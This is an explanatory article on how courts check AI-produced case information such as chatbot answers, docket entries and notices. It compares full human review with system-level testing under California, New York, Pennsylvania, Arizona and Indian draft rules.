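# Human oversight of AI outputs in court administration

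## How case information reaches the public, and where AI enters

Human oversight of AI outputs in court administration refers to how people check what automated systems tell litigants and the public about court business. Besides judicial decisions, courts issue administrative output such as hearing notices, entries in the case record, translations, and answers to phone enquiries. Software now produces part of this output. Some of that software only copies a hearing date from a database to a screen, while some uses language models, which compose text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Court staff often don't read the result before the public does.

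Self-represented litigants depend most on this output. *Court Chatbots* (Souza and Zarnow, 2024), a guide from the National Center for State Courts, reports that millions of Americans go to court without a lawyer each year. A lawyer who sees an odd date will phone the clerk, but a tenant or divorcing parent may have nothing to compare the date with. Court deadlines are strict, and Thomson Reuters' *Guiding self-represented litigants* points out that a mistake can mean a missed deadline or the wrong document.

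### The docket, and why it runs late

Nearly all case information starts from the docket, the court's running record of a case. It lists in date order every filing by a party, every action by the judge and every notice from the clerk, as Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic's *How to Read a Docket* (2021) explains. California calls it the "register of actions", which California Government Code's *Section 69845* (2021) defines as the title of each case, its starting date and a dated memorandum of every later proceeding. People read the docket to learn a case's status, meaning what the parties have filed, what the judge has decided, and what comes next and when.

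The clerk, a court officer with a staff, keeps this record. In federal civil cases, Rule 79 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (*Title X. District Courts and Clerks*) requires the clerk to enter filings, appearances, orders, verdicts and judgments, each with a brief description. Rule 77 requires the clerk to send the parties notice of an order immediately after entering it, so a delay in entering the order also delays the notice. A party who never receives the notice generally gets no extra time to appeal.

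Before a litigant can read about a courtroom event, the judge rules or signs an order, the order goes to the clerk's office, a clerk picks a code and types a line, and the court's system copies that line to a public website. Indiana Courts' *Court and Clerk Records Access and Maintenance* (2026) gives a model entry for an order that a judge signed on January 4 and the clerk's office received on January 7. The clerk must date the entry by the day of entry and put the earlier date in the text. Backdating can reduce the time a litigant has to appeal. In an example from Missouri Courts' *Don't Backdate Judgments for Civil, Probate and Juvenile Cases*, a clerk who backdates a judgment by three days cuts a ten-day appeal period to seven. Indiana clerks also may not delete or amend an entry. They add a corrective one, so the mistake stays visible, and any person or program that reads only the first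 entry will get the wrong information.

Each court runs its own system, and the delays in posting information differ. The New York State Unified Court System warns that a next appearance may take a day or two to show up online. The Clerk of the Circuit Court of Cook County, which covers Chicago, says it may take a few days, and that the online docket holds brief summaries and is not the official record. At the Maricopa County Superior Court in Arizona, staff audit new information for up to 24 hours, so an entry can change after a litigant has read it.

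A docket can be out of date even when clerks meet their timeliness standard. The Duval County Clerk of Courts' *Clerk of Court Quarterly Timeliness Report* covers about seven million docket entries in the Florida county in the year to September 2025. Staff made between 98 and 100 per cent of them on time, depending on the type of case, against a standard of 80 per cent. But "on time" means within three business days (four for civil traffic cases). An order that a clerk receives on Monday and enters on Thursday counts as on time, even if it moved a hearing set for Tuesday.

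Some orders get priority. In Leon County, also in Florida, *Administrative Order 2025-01* (2025), issued by the chief judge of the Second Judicial Circuit, requires the clerk to pass on arrest orders the same day if they arrive in business hours, and sets similar time limits for orders that change whether someone stays in custody. It has no deadline for a postponed civil hearing.

The order followed a public dispute over errors in the county's records. The Leon County Clerk's Office's *Response to Chief Judge Allman's June 27, 2025 Letter* (2025) acknowledges that a deputy clerk, distracted when two court staff approached during a hearing, made a mistaken entry that led to a capias, an order for arrest. The office said it planned to use more AI for routine tasks, partly to reduce such mistakes. Ordinary software can also damage records, and much faster. When an upgrade to the county's public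 safety system failed in August 2026, it affected more than 1,200 court records within 89 seconds, according to WTXL's *Leon County court computer failure affected more than 1,200 records*. Some people's records showed "ghost cases" that did not exist.

### A tenant's question

In a hypothetical case, a tenant has an eviction hearing on Tuesday morning. At 4 p.m. on Monday the judge signs an order postponing it, but the clerk's office closes before anyone enters the order on the docket. The docket still lists the Tuesday hearing that evening, when the tenant asks the chatbot on the court's website whether it is still on.

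An online docket can be out of date even when court staff follow their normal schedule. In 2018 one court stopped telephoning and emailing parties about changed civil hearings and made them responsible for checking the online docket. Staff would usually update it by 3 p.m. on the court day before the hearing, according to the notice that Legal Professionals, Inc. (2018) reposted. A postponement at 4 p.m. would come too late for that update. If a chatbot relying on the docket then told a tenant that the hearing was still on, the tenant would lose a morning going to court. If the docket instead showed a postponement that the judge had just reversed, the same lag could make the tenant miss the hearing.

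### Four kinds of output

The simplest thing a court's software can do for the tenant is look up the record and show the date, time and courtroom unchanged. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Superior Court expands online tool to handle traffic tickets* reported that Los Angeles planned to launch a service of this type for traffic citations on August 17, 2026. Older chatbots, which Souza and Zarnow call rule-based, work similarly. They match keywords in the question to an answer that somebody wrote in advance, so they may pick the wrong answer but cannot invent a new one.

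A language model writes a new answer each time it is asked a question. CourtHelp, the Los Angeles court's generative assistant, has worked this way since July 2025, using information from the court's website and the state's Judicial Council, according to the Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court chatbot CourtHelp wins Justice Chin innovation award*. Contra Costa Superior Court (2026) announced its own chatbot, Coco, which offers general information about services, forms and procedures. The court warned that Coco was in beta, might make errors and could not give legal advice. Some chatbots on sale also answer questions about a particular case. eCourtDate's *Court AI Chatbots & Multilingual Voice Assistant* advertises one that connects to a court's case management system.

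Many such tools use retrieval-augmented generation, a design in which a language model answers from passages fetched from a fixed set of documents. The court first chooses the documents, such as its web pages, forms and local rules. Software splits them into short passages and stores each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software converts it into numbers too, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the model with the question and an instruction to answer only from those passages. For questions about case status, the system must also query the docket database by case number or name and give the model the result. The design appeals to courts because it gives them control over the answers, which staff can change by replacing a document, without retraining the model. However, answers can still be wrong if a document or docket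 is out of date.

Retrieval also leaves some risk of hallucination, a plausible statement by a generative system that is false or has no support in its sources. A model produces likely wording, and a sentence about a hearing usually includes a time and a room, so the model may supply them even when the retrieved record doesn't. Asked about Tuesday's hearing, a chatbot might add that the tenant can attend by video, because many courts allow it, though nothing in this court's documents does. The invented clause reads just like the true ones around it. Supplying the right passage makes this less likely, but the model can still run two passages together or drop a condition. Embley, Marz and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to AI for Courts*, a bulletin for court managers, list hallucination among their significant concerns about generative AI.

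Software can also generate or translate a whole document, such as a hearing notice or instructions. San Francisco's court launched a multilingual, AI-assisted divorce guide in July 2026 (*Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco Announces Launch of PARTWAYS*, 2026). The recipient may keep a document longer than a chat, show it to a relative and act on it weeks later, so an error in it has longer to do harm.

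The last kind of output is the docket entry. In Palm Beach County, Florida, software reads incoming electronic filings, verifies the case number, extracts the title and other details, and enters the document in the case management system. Embley and colleagues report that it handles about 12,000 filings a week, nearly a third of the county's electronic filings and the work of 22 full-time staff. Their bulletin first appeared in 2020, so the numbers may be several years old. They also report that the software makes fewer errors than human clerks. An error in the docket spreads further than a bad chatbot answer, however, because lookups, chatbots and notices all draw on the docket.

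### Where a wrong answer comes from

The tenant could receive a wrong answer for any of three reasons. In the example, the software finds the correct case and reads it correctly, but the record does not yet show that the judge has postponed the hearing. The software therefore reports the hearing as still scheduled, and a better language model would do the same.

The system may instead retrieve the wrong record, for example if the tenant has two cases with the same landlord or shares a name with someone else in the building. Sometimes there is no online record to find. The New York State Unified Court System does not display landlord-tenant cases online until the court has put them on its calendar, and removes them 14 days after the last appearance. If a search finds nothing, a chatbot could easily tell the tenant that they have no case when they may have one.

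A system can also have the right record and misstate it. In American court usage, a hearing that is "continued" has been postponed, so a model or a translation that takes the word in its everyday sense will tell the tenant the opposite of what the judge ordered. Dates can be misread too. When Indiana's appellate courts changed computer systems, Indiana Courts explained to users that the left-hand column of the docket gave the date of the event in old entries but the date the clerk made the entry in new ones. The date of a future hearing might appear only in the description. Software that took the left-hand date for the hearing date would then be wrong, even though the docket was correct.

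All three faults can put the same false sentence on the tenant's screen. A court can tell them apart afterwards only if it saved the answer along with the docket as it stood when the answer was given.

### Where a person can check

A person can step in at four points. The earliest is before release, when someone checks each output before anyone outside the court sees it, a step known in policies as human-in-the-loop. Some systems give their output a confidence score from 0 to 100, and Souza and Zarnow describe how a court can send low-scoring outputs to a person. The score would not help the tenant, because it rates how well the software has identified the key information. Information identified correctly from a docket that is four hours behind can still deserve a high score.

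Courts that check a sample of filings do so after the case information has been released. In Palm Beach County, people at first double-checked everything the docketing software did. The county later switched to reviewing 15 per cent of all filings, including those that human clerks had docketed.

Staff can also test the whole system before launch and at intervals afterwards. Alaska's court system drew up 91 test questions for its probate chatbot, according to the *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader's Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026). Test results can depend heavily on who asks the questions. Embley and colleagues report that New Jersey's chatbot reached 80 per cent accuracy with central office staff, but fell to about 30 per cent when more than 10,000 other court employees tried it and asked things nobody had anticipated. Staff added answers until accuracy returned to 80 per cent, and only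 then put the chatbot on the public website. Performance can also decline as procedures and users' questions change, which Souza and Zarnow call drift.

The last check, and the one that costs the court least, is a complaint. It relies on the litigant to notice the error and find the right office. New York's web team, for example, cannot correct a case record and sends people back to the court whose staff entered it.

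Sampling, testing and monitoring together make up system-level checking, also called human-on-the-loop. Embley and colleagues use the second term to cover two protections that are very different for a litigant. They define it as the power to override an automated action before it occurs, but they also apply it to Palm Beach staff correcting errors that the software has already made.

None of these checks would reliably protect the tenant. A reviewer on Monday evening, or an auditor working from a sample, would approve the chatbot's answer after comparing it with the docket, because the two agree. A test would catch the problem only if it included an order that a judge had signed but no clerk had entered. To get the answer right that evening, somebody would have to ask the judge's staff, or the chatbot would have to give the time of the last update and warn that the hearing might have moved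 since.

Courts and their advisers have drawn three conclusions about how much human checking such systems need. Some think a person should review every AI output before it reaches a litigant or the public. Others think courts should test, sample and monitor the system, and let it answer without prior approval once it has proved reliable for that type of task. A third group would limit the system to showing the tenant the docket entry or text that staff have already approved, and leave everything else to a person.

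## The case for human review of every AI output before release

Some people think a court employee should read every AI output before a litigant sees it, because courts have authority over litigants. If a notice sets an eviction hearing for 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the tenant has to attend then or risk losing their home, and nobody outside the court can offer a second opinion on the date. Someone at the court therefore has to answer for the notice, and supporters of full review think nobody can do that without reading all of it.

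A person who reviews an output before release can answer for it. They can compare the date in a notice with the judge's order, hold the notice back if the two differ, and explain what happened if a released notice turns out to be wrong. The Leon County clerk's office could explain its mistaken arrest entry because a deputy clerk had made it. If an unreviewed chatbot gives a tenant the wrong date, the court may have a log of the answer but no one on its staff who had a reason to believe it.

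Judges already check the work of junior staff in this way. The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says judges must check AI output much as they would verify the work of a paralegal or law clerk. If anything, AI output needs closer checking, because a language model may state a guess as confidently as a fact, whereas a law clerk who isn't sure of a date can leave a query in the margin.

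One objection is that the head of a clerk's office answers for every docket entry without reading them all. But a deputy who saw the order typed each one. A stronger objection is that courts already send out some output that no one reads first. When a tenant looks up a case online at 9 p.m., software fetches the docket entry and displays it. Supporters of review can reply that a clerk has already taken responsibility for those words and the software has added none. Their rule would then cover only new wording, such as a generated notice, a translation or a chatbot's paraphrase of the docket. That limit seems reasonable, although a lookup can still display an entry from the wrong case.

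The weakest step in the argument is the claim that officials must read an output to be accountable for it. An official could test a chatbot, approve it and accept responsibility for everything it tells people. *Judicial Branch Administration* (2025), from the Judicial Council of California's Artificial Intelligence Task Force, attaches a model policy of February 2025 that seems to allow this, because it places responsibility on the person who "authorizes or uses" an AI output. However, an official who has only tested the chatbot knows how often it was right in the test but nothing about the tenant's hearing. The tenant will act on one answer, so a check of that answer is worth more to the tenant than a good average. The case for review therefore rests mostly on what the responsible person knows when the output is released.

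The case for full review also depends on reading being much quicker than writing. Assuming, for illustration, that each check takes one minute, the 12,000 filings that Palm Beach County's software handles each week would take 200 hours to check, or five full-time staff. At four minutes per check, the county would need 20 staff, nearly as many as the 22 whose work the software does. Reviewing every output is affordable only if each check is short, and short checks may miss errors.

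### California's rule and how it changed

California's courts publicly debated how to word a duty of human review. The Judicial Council of California's *Rule 10.430. Generative artificial intelligence use policies* (2025) took effect on September 1, 2025. The council makes policy for the state's courts. Its rule governs AI outputs only indirectly, by requiring any court that does not prohibit generative AI to adopt its own policy by December 15, 2025. Each policy must contain six requirements. Four concern confidential data, discrimination, offensive content and compliance with other laws. The other two, on accuracy and disclosure, come closest to a duty of human review.

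The accuracy clause applies to court staff and judicial officers who "create or use" generative AI material. They must take reasonable steps to verify that the material is accurate and to correct any false or hallucinated output in what they use. "Court staff" covers contractors, volunteers and anyone else working on the court's behalf, so the duty could reach a company that builds a court's chatbot. For judges, the rule covers only work outside their adjudicative role, such as administration. A separate advisory standard covers their use of AI in deciding cases.

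The disclosure clause applies when the final version of a written, visual or audio work for the public consists entirely of generative AI outputs. The court must then add a clear label, watermark or statement that describes how it used AI and identifies the system.

The task force had circulated an earlier text, SP25-01, for comment from March 13 to April 17, 2025. On its face, that text came closer to requiring that someone read everything.

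| | Proposal, March 2025 | Rule, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Courts that need a policy | Those that permit generative AI | Those that do not prohibit it |
| Checking | Review the material for accuracy and completeness | Take reasonable steps to verify that the material is accurate |
| Correcting | No express duty | Take reasonable steps to correct errors in any material used |
| Disclosure | When AI outputs are a "substantial portion" of a written or visual work | When a written, visual or audio work consists entirely of AI outputs |
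| Content of the label | Left to the model policy | How the court used AI, and which system |

The task force received 19 comments. Its report to the council, which accompanies the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025), explains each change. The first change listed came from Judge Karnow of the San Francisco court, who noticed that the proposal would not have applied to a court with no position on AI, even if its staff used AI every day.

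The change from "review" to "reasonable steps" began as an attempt to strengthen the rule. Two commenters pointed out that an employee could comply with the proposal by reading an AI draft, noticing a mistake and leaving it in. The task force agreed and added a duty to correct mistakes. It chose "reasonable steps" so that courts could tell whether somebody had complied, and it dropped "complete" for similar reasons.

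Both choices weakened the duty in ways that matter for case information. Reviewing a text requires someone to look at it, but testing a system on sample questions could count as a reasonable step to verify what it produces, even if nobody looks at the answer a particular tenant receives. The task force did not give this as a reason for the change, but the new wording allows it. Dropping "complete" matters because an accurate answer can still do harm. A chatbot could give the tenant the correct hearing date but fail to mention that a written response is due a week earlier.

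### Who gets told about the AI

Twelve commenters wanted opposing changes to the disclosure clause. Several wanted courts to disclose any use of AI, including in drafts. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor at Loyola Law School, suggested defining a "substantial portion" as anything above 20 per cent of the text, or any AI content that materially influenced it.

Courts mostly wanted less disclosure. The Los Angeles court argued that if staff already had to review AI text and verify its accuracy, a label would be redundant, and gave the example of a routine email reply. Placer County's court made a similar point about memoranda that AI drafts and an employee then reviews. San Francisco's court said that because text passes through many drafts and people reuse it, nobody could label it reliably without tracking AI use from the start.

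The task force thought it was too early to define "substantial" because courts were only beginning to find uses for the technology. It also worried that broad labelling would cause unjustified mistrust, since readers may assume that labelled text is unreliable or that no human was involved. It therefore required labels only for wholly AI-generated work. It gave chatbots as its example, reasoning that people should know when they are dealing with AI and not a person.

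The public therefore learns little from the label about how carefully a notice was checked. A clerk who carefully reads an AI-written hearing notice and approves it unchanged must label it, but a clerk who rewrites one sentence and skims the rest arguably need not, because the notice no longer consists entirely of AI output. A litigant who received both notices would probably trust the unlabeled one more, even though it was checked less carefully.

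The task force's explanation of this clause is also evidence that the rule does not require review before release. The Judicial Council of California report says the label covers content that no person has created or edited. Someone could still read such content without editing it, but the task force's leading example is a chatbot, which replies within seconds, and the task force does not suggest that anyone would read the replies first.

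### Lookups and live chatbots

The rule covers only generative AI, which it defines as a system that produces new content in response to a user's input. The definition excludes content that is "pre-programmed or explicitly retrieved". A plain docket lookup and an older, rule-based chatbot therefore fall outside the rule. Supporters of review might draw the same line between words that a person has already approved and words that are new.

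The rule does not apply to a docket line that the tenant's chatbot only displays, but it does apply to a sentence the chatbot writes from that line, such as "Your hearing is still on for Tuesday". The proposal had defined generative AI as working only from the data on which its developers trained it. Delfino objected that this definition missed retrieval-augmented generation. The task force adopted most of Delfino's replacement text, and the final definition includes systems with real-time access to databases.

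The rule does not cover other kinds of AI. Docketing software such as Palm Beach County's may produce no new content in the rule's sense. Placer County's court asked the task force for guidance on AI that doesn't generate text, to reduce confusion as courts adopt such tools. The task force said it would consider this as time and resources allowed. So the rule may not cover the errors that spread furthest, those in the docket itself.

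The rule refers to court-run chatbots only once, to exempt them from a restriction on confidential information. Staff may not enter such information into a "public" generative AI system, and the definition of such a system excludes any tool that the court operates to give outsiders access to court data. Hill (2025), the task force's chair, repeated the exemption in a presentation to the council, *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work*. The exemption makes sense as a privacy rule, since a chatbot could hardly answer a question about the tenant's case without handling the tenant's details. But it also shows that the drafters considered chatbots that pass court data to the public and wrote no accuracy rule specifically for them.

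It is unclear whether the remaining clause, on general accuracy, can apply to a chatbot answer that no employee reads. On a strict reading, the court is using the answer to inform the tenant, so a member of staff must read and verify it. On the loosest reading, the duty falls on nobody, because the tenant typed the question and the software replied, so no member of staff created or used the answer. The most sensible reading lies between the two. The staff and contractors who set up the chatbot create its material in advance, so they must take reasonable steps to make its answers accurate, such as testing it and correcting the documents it draws on. The text permits this reading but does not require it, so a court that adopts the rule's wording unchanged will face the same uncertainty.

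SEIU California, a labour union organisation, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, asked the task force to define prohibited uses. They suggested that public chatbots and translation services might carry unacceptable risks once courts counted the cost of reviewing and correcting their output. They also wanted compulsory testing before any tool reached the public and monitoring by named staff afterwards. The task force declined to list acceptable uses because it thought any list would be both too broad and too narrow, and would soon be out of date. It set aside the testing and monitoring proposals as beyond the scope of the consultation. Susan Bassi, a journalist who opposed letting judges and court staff use AI, would accept it for improving notices of hearings and filings only with public oversight and independent audits, neither of which the final rule requires.

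The rule sets a minimum that individual courts can exceed. Its commentary allows a court to prohibit AI for particular tasks or require approval before staff use it. A county court could also adopt a policy requiring an employee to read every AI output before release.

### New York, Pennsylvania and Arizona

New York imposes a stricter duty on its court staff. The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires any judge or employee who produces content with generative AI to "thoroughly review" it and make the necessary revisions. The policy does not limit this duty to reasonable steps. All users remain accountable for their final work product, and the policy warns them not to rely on generative AI for accurate information.

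New York's policy also separates approval of a tool from approval of its output. Staff may use only products on an approved list, which in October 2025 included Microsoft's Copilot Chat, the free version of ChatGPT and the translation program Trados Studio. Being on the list means only that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task, and staff must still review its output. This is close to the opposite of class approval, in which a court certifies a tool as reliable for a type of task so that nobody has to check each result.

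Under the policy, an employee who wants help answering the tenant may not paste docket numbers or party names into ChatGPT, because the policy treats both as confidential. The employee could use a tool that the court system controls, but would have to check the draft before sending it. Staff who use AI to summarize a document for the public must compare the summary with the original. This last duty is unusually useful because it specifies what the reviewer should check against. For a postponed hearing, the original is the judge's signed order, not the docket.

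However, the duties fall on the "user", meaning a judge or employee. A tenant who types a question into a court's chatbot is not a user in this sense, and the policy has no provision for chatbots that the court offers to the public. That may change, as an advisory committee is studying how both litigants and staff use AI and will recommend protections (New York State Unified Court System, 2026).

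The wording of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's interim policy comes closest to requiring human review of every output. Its commentary includes the sentence "humans must review GenAI output" and makes staff responsible for the accuracy of any AI information they incorporate into their work. The policy took effect on December 8, 2025. Two days later, the Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board advised that judges should always provide human verification of AI outputs and should let staff use AI only as far as the judges can oversee it. Yet the court's policy also permits chatbots for the public, and a live chatbot can't comply if a human must review every output. The policy is consistent if the duty covers only what staff incorporate into their own work, but then it doesn't require review of chatbot answers, which go straight to the public and are the output that self-represented litigants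 are most likely to see.

Section 1-509 of the Arizona Code of Judicial Administration, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technology and Large Language Models* (2024), requires court personnel to review their AI-generated material for errors, omissions, hallucinations and bias before releasing it. Public-facing tools, which answer people without this review, must instead be "thoroughly tested" before a court deploys them, so that they don't give the public false, illegal or misleading information.

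The Arizona Supreme Court's *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration § 1-509* (2025) did not change either rule, but created a category of tools that courts may use only for testing and pilots. Staff may not put live court data into these tools unless they first redact or anonymise it. This protects litigants' privacy, but it limits what a pilot can reveal about case status, because a copied, anonymised docket won't reproduce the delay between a signed order and its entry.

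The High Court of Kerala and other Indian High Courts have adopted policies that require a human officer to verify AI output.

### What follows for a hearing date

The California, New York and Arizona rules do not mention case status, and neither does Pennsylvania's ethics guidance, so any limit on what AI may tell a litigant about a hearing has to come from the general duties.

Under those duties, a message confirming the tenant's hearing oddly gets the least scrutiny at night, when the office is closed and the tenant can't phone anyone to confirm it. If an employee uses AI at 8 a.m. on Tuesday to draft the message as an email, all four states require the employee to check the draft, though in California reasonable steps are enough. If the court's chatbot writes the same sentence at 9 p.m. on Monday, Arizona requires the court to have tested the chatbot. California requires a label and,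 on the middle reading, some effort to make the answers accurate. New York's policy doesn't address the situation, and Pennsylvania's can be read either way.

A supporter of review would close this gap by applying the staff rule to every AI output. The chatbot could still draft replies, but an employee would read each one before sending it. Outside office hours, the tenant would get the docket entry, a fixed message or nothing. Generated notices and translations would be easier to review because they can usually wait. A court that sends the same translated instructions to thousands of people needs to check the translation only once.

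### Arizona's avatars

Arizona's Supreme Court publishes some AI output that people approve first. Since March 2025 it has announced its rulings in short videos presented by Daniel and Victoria, two AI-generated characters who look like news reporters. Chief Justice Ann Timmer wanted the public to understand the court's decisions better after an angry reaction to its 2024 ruling that a near-total abortion ban from the Civil War era could be enforced.

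People write the scripts for the Arizona Supreme Court's AI-generated avatars, and the AI never interprets the rulings. Govindarao (2025) reported in *Arizona's Supreme Court says it created two 'quite realistic' AI-generated avatars* that the justice who wrote the opinion also drafts a news release, and the whole bench must approve its wording. The justice then works with the court's communications team to turn the release into a script. KGUN 9 also reported that the scripts are based on a summary by the justice who wrote the opinion. According to Voice Media Group, the script goes through another round of changes and approval before the court's spokesperson, Alberto Rodriguez, puts it into Creatify, the program that makes the video.

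This process satisfies the argument from accountability about as well as any could. If a video misdescribes a ruling, the court knows which justice wrote the summary and which colleagues approved the release it was based on. With AI, a video that might otherwise take hours is still ready in about 30 minutes. Only the delivery remains to be checked, for errors such as mispronounced names. The Spanish versions the court was considering would need more care, because their scripts would contain new wording that the justices who approved the English might not be able to read.

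The court also labels the videos as AI-generated in a line of the text description, but Mason Kortz of Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, quoted by Govindarao, thought the disclaimer should be more prominent. California's rule might not require a label, since people wrote the script and the work arguably does not consist entirely of AI output.

The process works because a ruling is finished before anyone writes the script, every viewer gets the same video, and nobody misses a hearing if the video appears a day late. By contrast, the tenant's question on Monday evening concerns one case, and the answer changed at 4 p.m. and will be useless by Tuesday afternoon.

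## The case for checking the system instead of each output

A chatbot that answers a tenant's question at 9 p.m. has to reply before any employee reads the answer. Supporters of system-level checking accept this and would have staff test the chatbot before launch, sample its answers and watch for changes. They think this would protect more litigants than having an employee read each answer.

Part of their case is practical. A court that paid people to read thousands of routine results a week would lose much of the saving that led it to buy software like Palm Beach County's. A live answer also loses value while it waits for review. The tenant needs to know tonight whether to arrange childcare or time off work, and an answer a clerk approves at 8 a.m. arrives only an hour before the hearing.

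Testing a chatbot can reveal faults that a reviewer reading individual answers would miss. Suppose that 5 per cent of questions concern a "continued" (postponed) hearing, and that the chatbot misreads the word 40 per cent of the time. A reviewer who reads 50 answers a day will see about one such mistake, correct it and move on. If several reviewers share the work, each may think the mistake is a one-off. A tester who asks 100 questions about continued hearings will get about 40 wrong answers in an afternoon, and staff can then fix the cause for everyone who asks later.

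Testers can also recreate the docketing delay that would keep a reviewer from catching the error in the tenant's case. They can put a signed order in a dummy case, leave it off the docket, and see whether the chatbot confirms the old date without a warning.

Testing is poor at detecting rare errors. If a chatbot answers 300 test questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. That assumes the test questions resemble real ones. At that rate, a chatbot answering 10,000 questions a month would get 100 wrong. Supporters can reply that clerks make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is with the errors that remain after a person has read every answer. Even so, a court might accept 100 wrong answers a month about parking but should not accept 100 about eviction hearings. Checking the system instead of each output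 therefore requires some way of sorting tasks by the harm an error could do.

### Four levels of risk

The AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts, which brings together the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute, published *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* in February 2025. The paper sorts tasks into four levels of risk and matches each level to a type of human checking. The consortium's *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice*, published that August, kept the levels but moved some tasks between them.

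| Level | Examples, February 2025 | Examples, August 2025 | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Meeting summaries, first drafts of emails, retrieving data from routine court filings | Much the same, but retrieval only "for internal use"; also dashboards and courthouse wayfinding kiosks | A person monitors the output (human-on-the-loop) |
| Moderate | Drafting an opinion, research on a reliable platform | Research, transcription, help with routine procedural filings | A person verifies the output (human-in-the-loop) |
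| High | Uses that may affect a person's rights, such as predicting reoffending | Legal interpretation or analysis that could directly affect rights or due process, including drafting an opinion | A person reviews and revises the output and makes the decision (human-in-the-loop) |
| Unacceptable | Automating decisions about life and death, family relations, incarceration, health or housing | The same, plus other decisions that could cause material harm, and judging whether a witness is credible | Courts should not use AI |

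The words "for internal use" matter most for case information. In February, retrieving data from a routine filing counted as minimal risk wherever the data went next. Since August, a clerk's use of software to look up a hearing date still counts as minimal risk, but a chatbot giving the tenant the same date does not. The August text does not explain the change, but a likely reason is that a clerk who sees an odd date can check the file and the tenant can't.

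The August text also includes much of what supporters of system-level checking want. Under it, courts should test tools before launch and keep measuring them for decline afterwards, more often and in more depth where the risk is higher. The test questions should keep changing so that a vendor cannot prepare its product for them. But the text adds this testing to human review at the moderate and high levels, and supporters want it to replace that review.

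### Where the August text leaves chatbots

The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts rates public-facing tools, including chatbots and form fillers, as moderate to high risk. It calls for a "mandatory human-in-the-loop" for tools at those two levels, meaning a person who engages with the output and can revise it before use. But in its passage on public-facing tools, the consortium says the level of oversight "will vary" with the tool's function and its potential effect on access to justice, and does not require a human in the loop.

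These statements are hard to reconcile. They would be consistent if oversight varied only between the verification required for moderate risk and the closer legal review required for high risk. But that reading would also rule out live chatbots, and the consortium never tells courts to switch theirs off.

Under an odder reading, the tenant would be the human in the loop. The definition refers to a "human user", and elsewhere the text puts the burden of accuracy "always on the user of AI". The person typing into a chatbot is its user in the ordinary sense. But the tenant asked the question because they didn't know the answer, so they are badly placed to verify it.

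The mandatory rule most plausibly applies to tools that professionals use. The document's stated audience is people considering AI tools "for use by legal professionals", and public-facing tools get only a short paragraph. On this reading, a court may run a live chatbot and choose suitable oversight for it, but the court has only a warning that the risk is moderate to high and no rule about what to do.

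The February text has a similar inconsistency. It allows monitoring alone for minimal-risk uses, but one item on its checklist is whether staff "personally review and verify all AI-generated content" before using it in court work. It does clearly require any public-facing generative tool to state in its interface that it uses AI.

### Class approval in India's draft

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026*, a draft released for comment on June 3, goes further than the consortium by writing class approval into a rule. The regulations would apply to both administration and judging in the Supreme Court, the High Courts and every court and tribunal below them.

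The default rule in Regulation 8(3) is close to full review, since courts must treat any AI output as advisory and take reasonable care to verify it before using it. The regulation makes two exceptions. The officer responsible for a tool may dispense with verification by recording reasons in writing. And if a court uses a tool only for administrative work, its outputs need no prior check once the court's AI Secretariat has certified that the tool has "established reliability", which satisfies the verification requirement "on a class basis".

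The written waiver at least creates a record, because a named officer decides to skip the check and gives a reason that others can challenge. But its wording also covers work outside administration, so an officer could waive the check on a case summary that a judge will read. Class approval covers only administration, but it applies to every output the tool produces, and the draft does not set an expiry date for the certificate or require the secretariat to record its reasons.

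Administration is also a broad category here, covering every court function other than adjudication. The draft's examples are scheduling, issuing notices and summonses, and keeping records. Litigants learn when to appear in court from these outputs.

The draft doesn't define "established reliability". A district judge would head the secretariat, with a staff of legal and technical experts, but the draft gives it no minimum accuracy, no required number of tests and no instruction to compare the tool with human clerks. The authority that approves a tool may order testing in an isolated environment but doesn't have to. The National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026) similarly objects that the assessments required before approval have no measurable standard for accuracy or reliability. It proposes national test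 sets in several languages, with a minimum score for each level of risk. Such a score would make class approval much easier to defend, since the public could see what the certificate meant.

Other parts of the draft seem to conflict with class approval. Regulation 12 requires a human in the loop for uses that pose higher risks to "any lawful right of a person". Regulation 19 makes every permitted use subject to the "supervision and verification" of nominated officers. Read strictly, these provisions would leave class approval with no effect. The drafters may have meant that an officer verifies the tool while the certificate replaces the check on each output, but the text does not make clear which provision prevails.

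### What regulation 19 asks of each output

Regulation 19 lists the permitted uses of AI and adds specific checks to some of them.

| Output | Specific check in regulation 19 |
|---|---|
| Transcripts of proceedings | A designated officer reviews them and certifies their accuracy |
| Translations of orders and other legal documents | A person verifies accuracy and fidelity to the original |
| Fraud detection in administrative processes | A person reviews every output before anyone acts on it |
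| Chatbots for litigants | Human oversight "of their functioning" |
| Generated notices and summonses | None |
| Hearing schedules and daily case lists | None |

The chatbot clause is in effect system-level checking, because someone can oversee how a chatbot functions without reading its replies. The university objects that the draft does not define this oversight or specify who performs it, what principles they follow, or whether they must assess the output independently or may simply approve it.

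The treatment of notices is more surprising, because a summons, which tells someone when to appear, can usually wait an hour for a clerk to look at it, unlike a chat reply. The argument from live answers therefore doesn't apply, which leaves only the argument from volume. The drafters may have had simple software in mind, since the clause describes prescribed forms that a program fills in with data from the record. Such a program cannot invent wording, but if the record holds the wrong date, the program will copy it onto the summons, and regulation 19 adds no specific check to prevent this.

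### Assessments, audits and incidents

A court that stops reading individual outputs needs another way to find errors, and the draft sets out a fairly full one. Before approval, a Technical and Ethical Impact Assessment must cover the tool's purpose and design, its training data, its security, the risks of error and hallucination, and the procedures for reporting incidents and redressing harm. Each court then records the tool, its audits and its incidents in a register. Audits must take place at least once a year.

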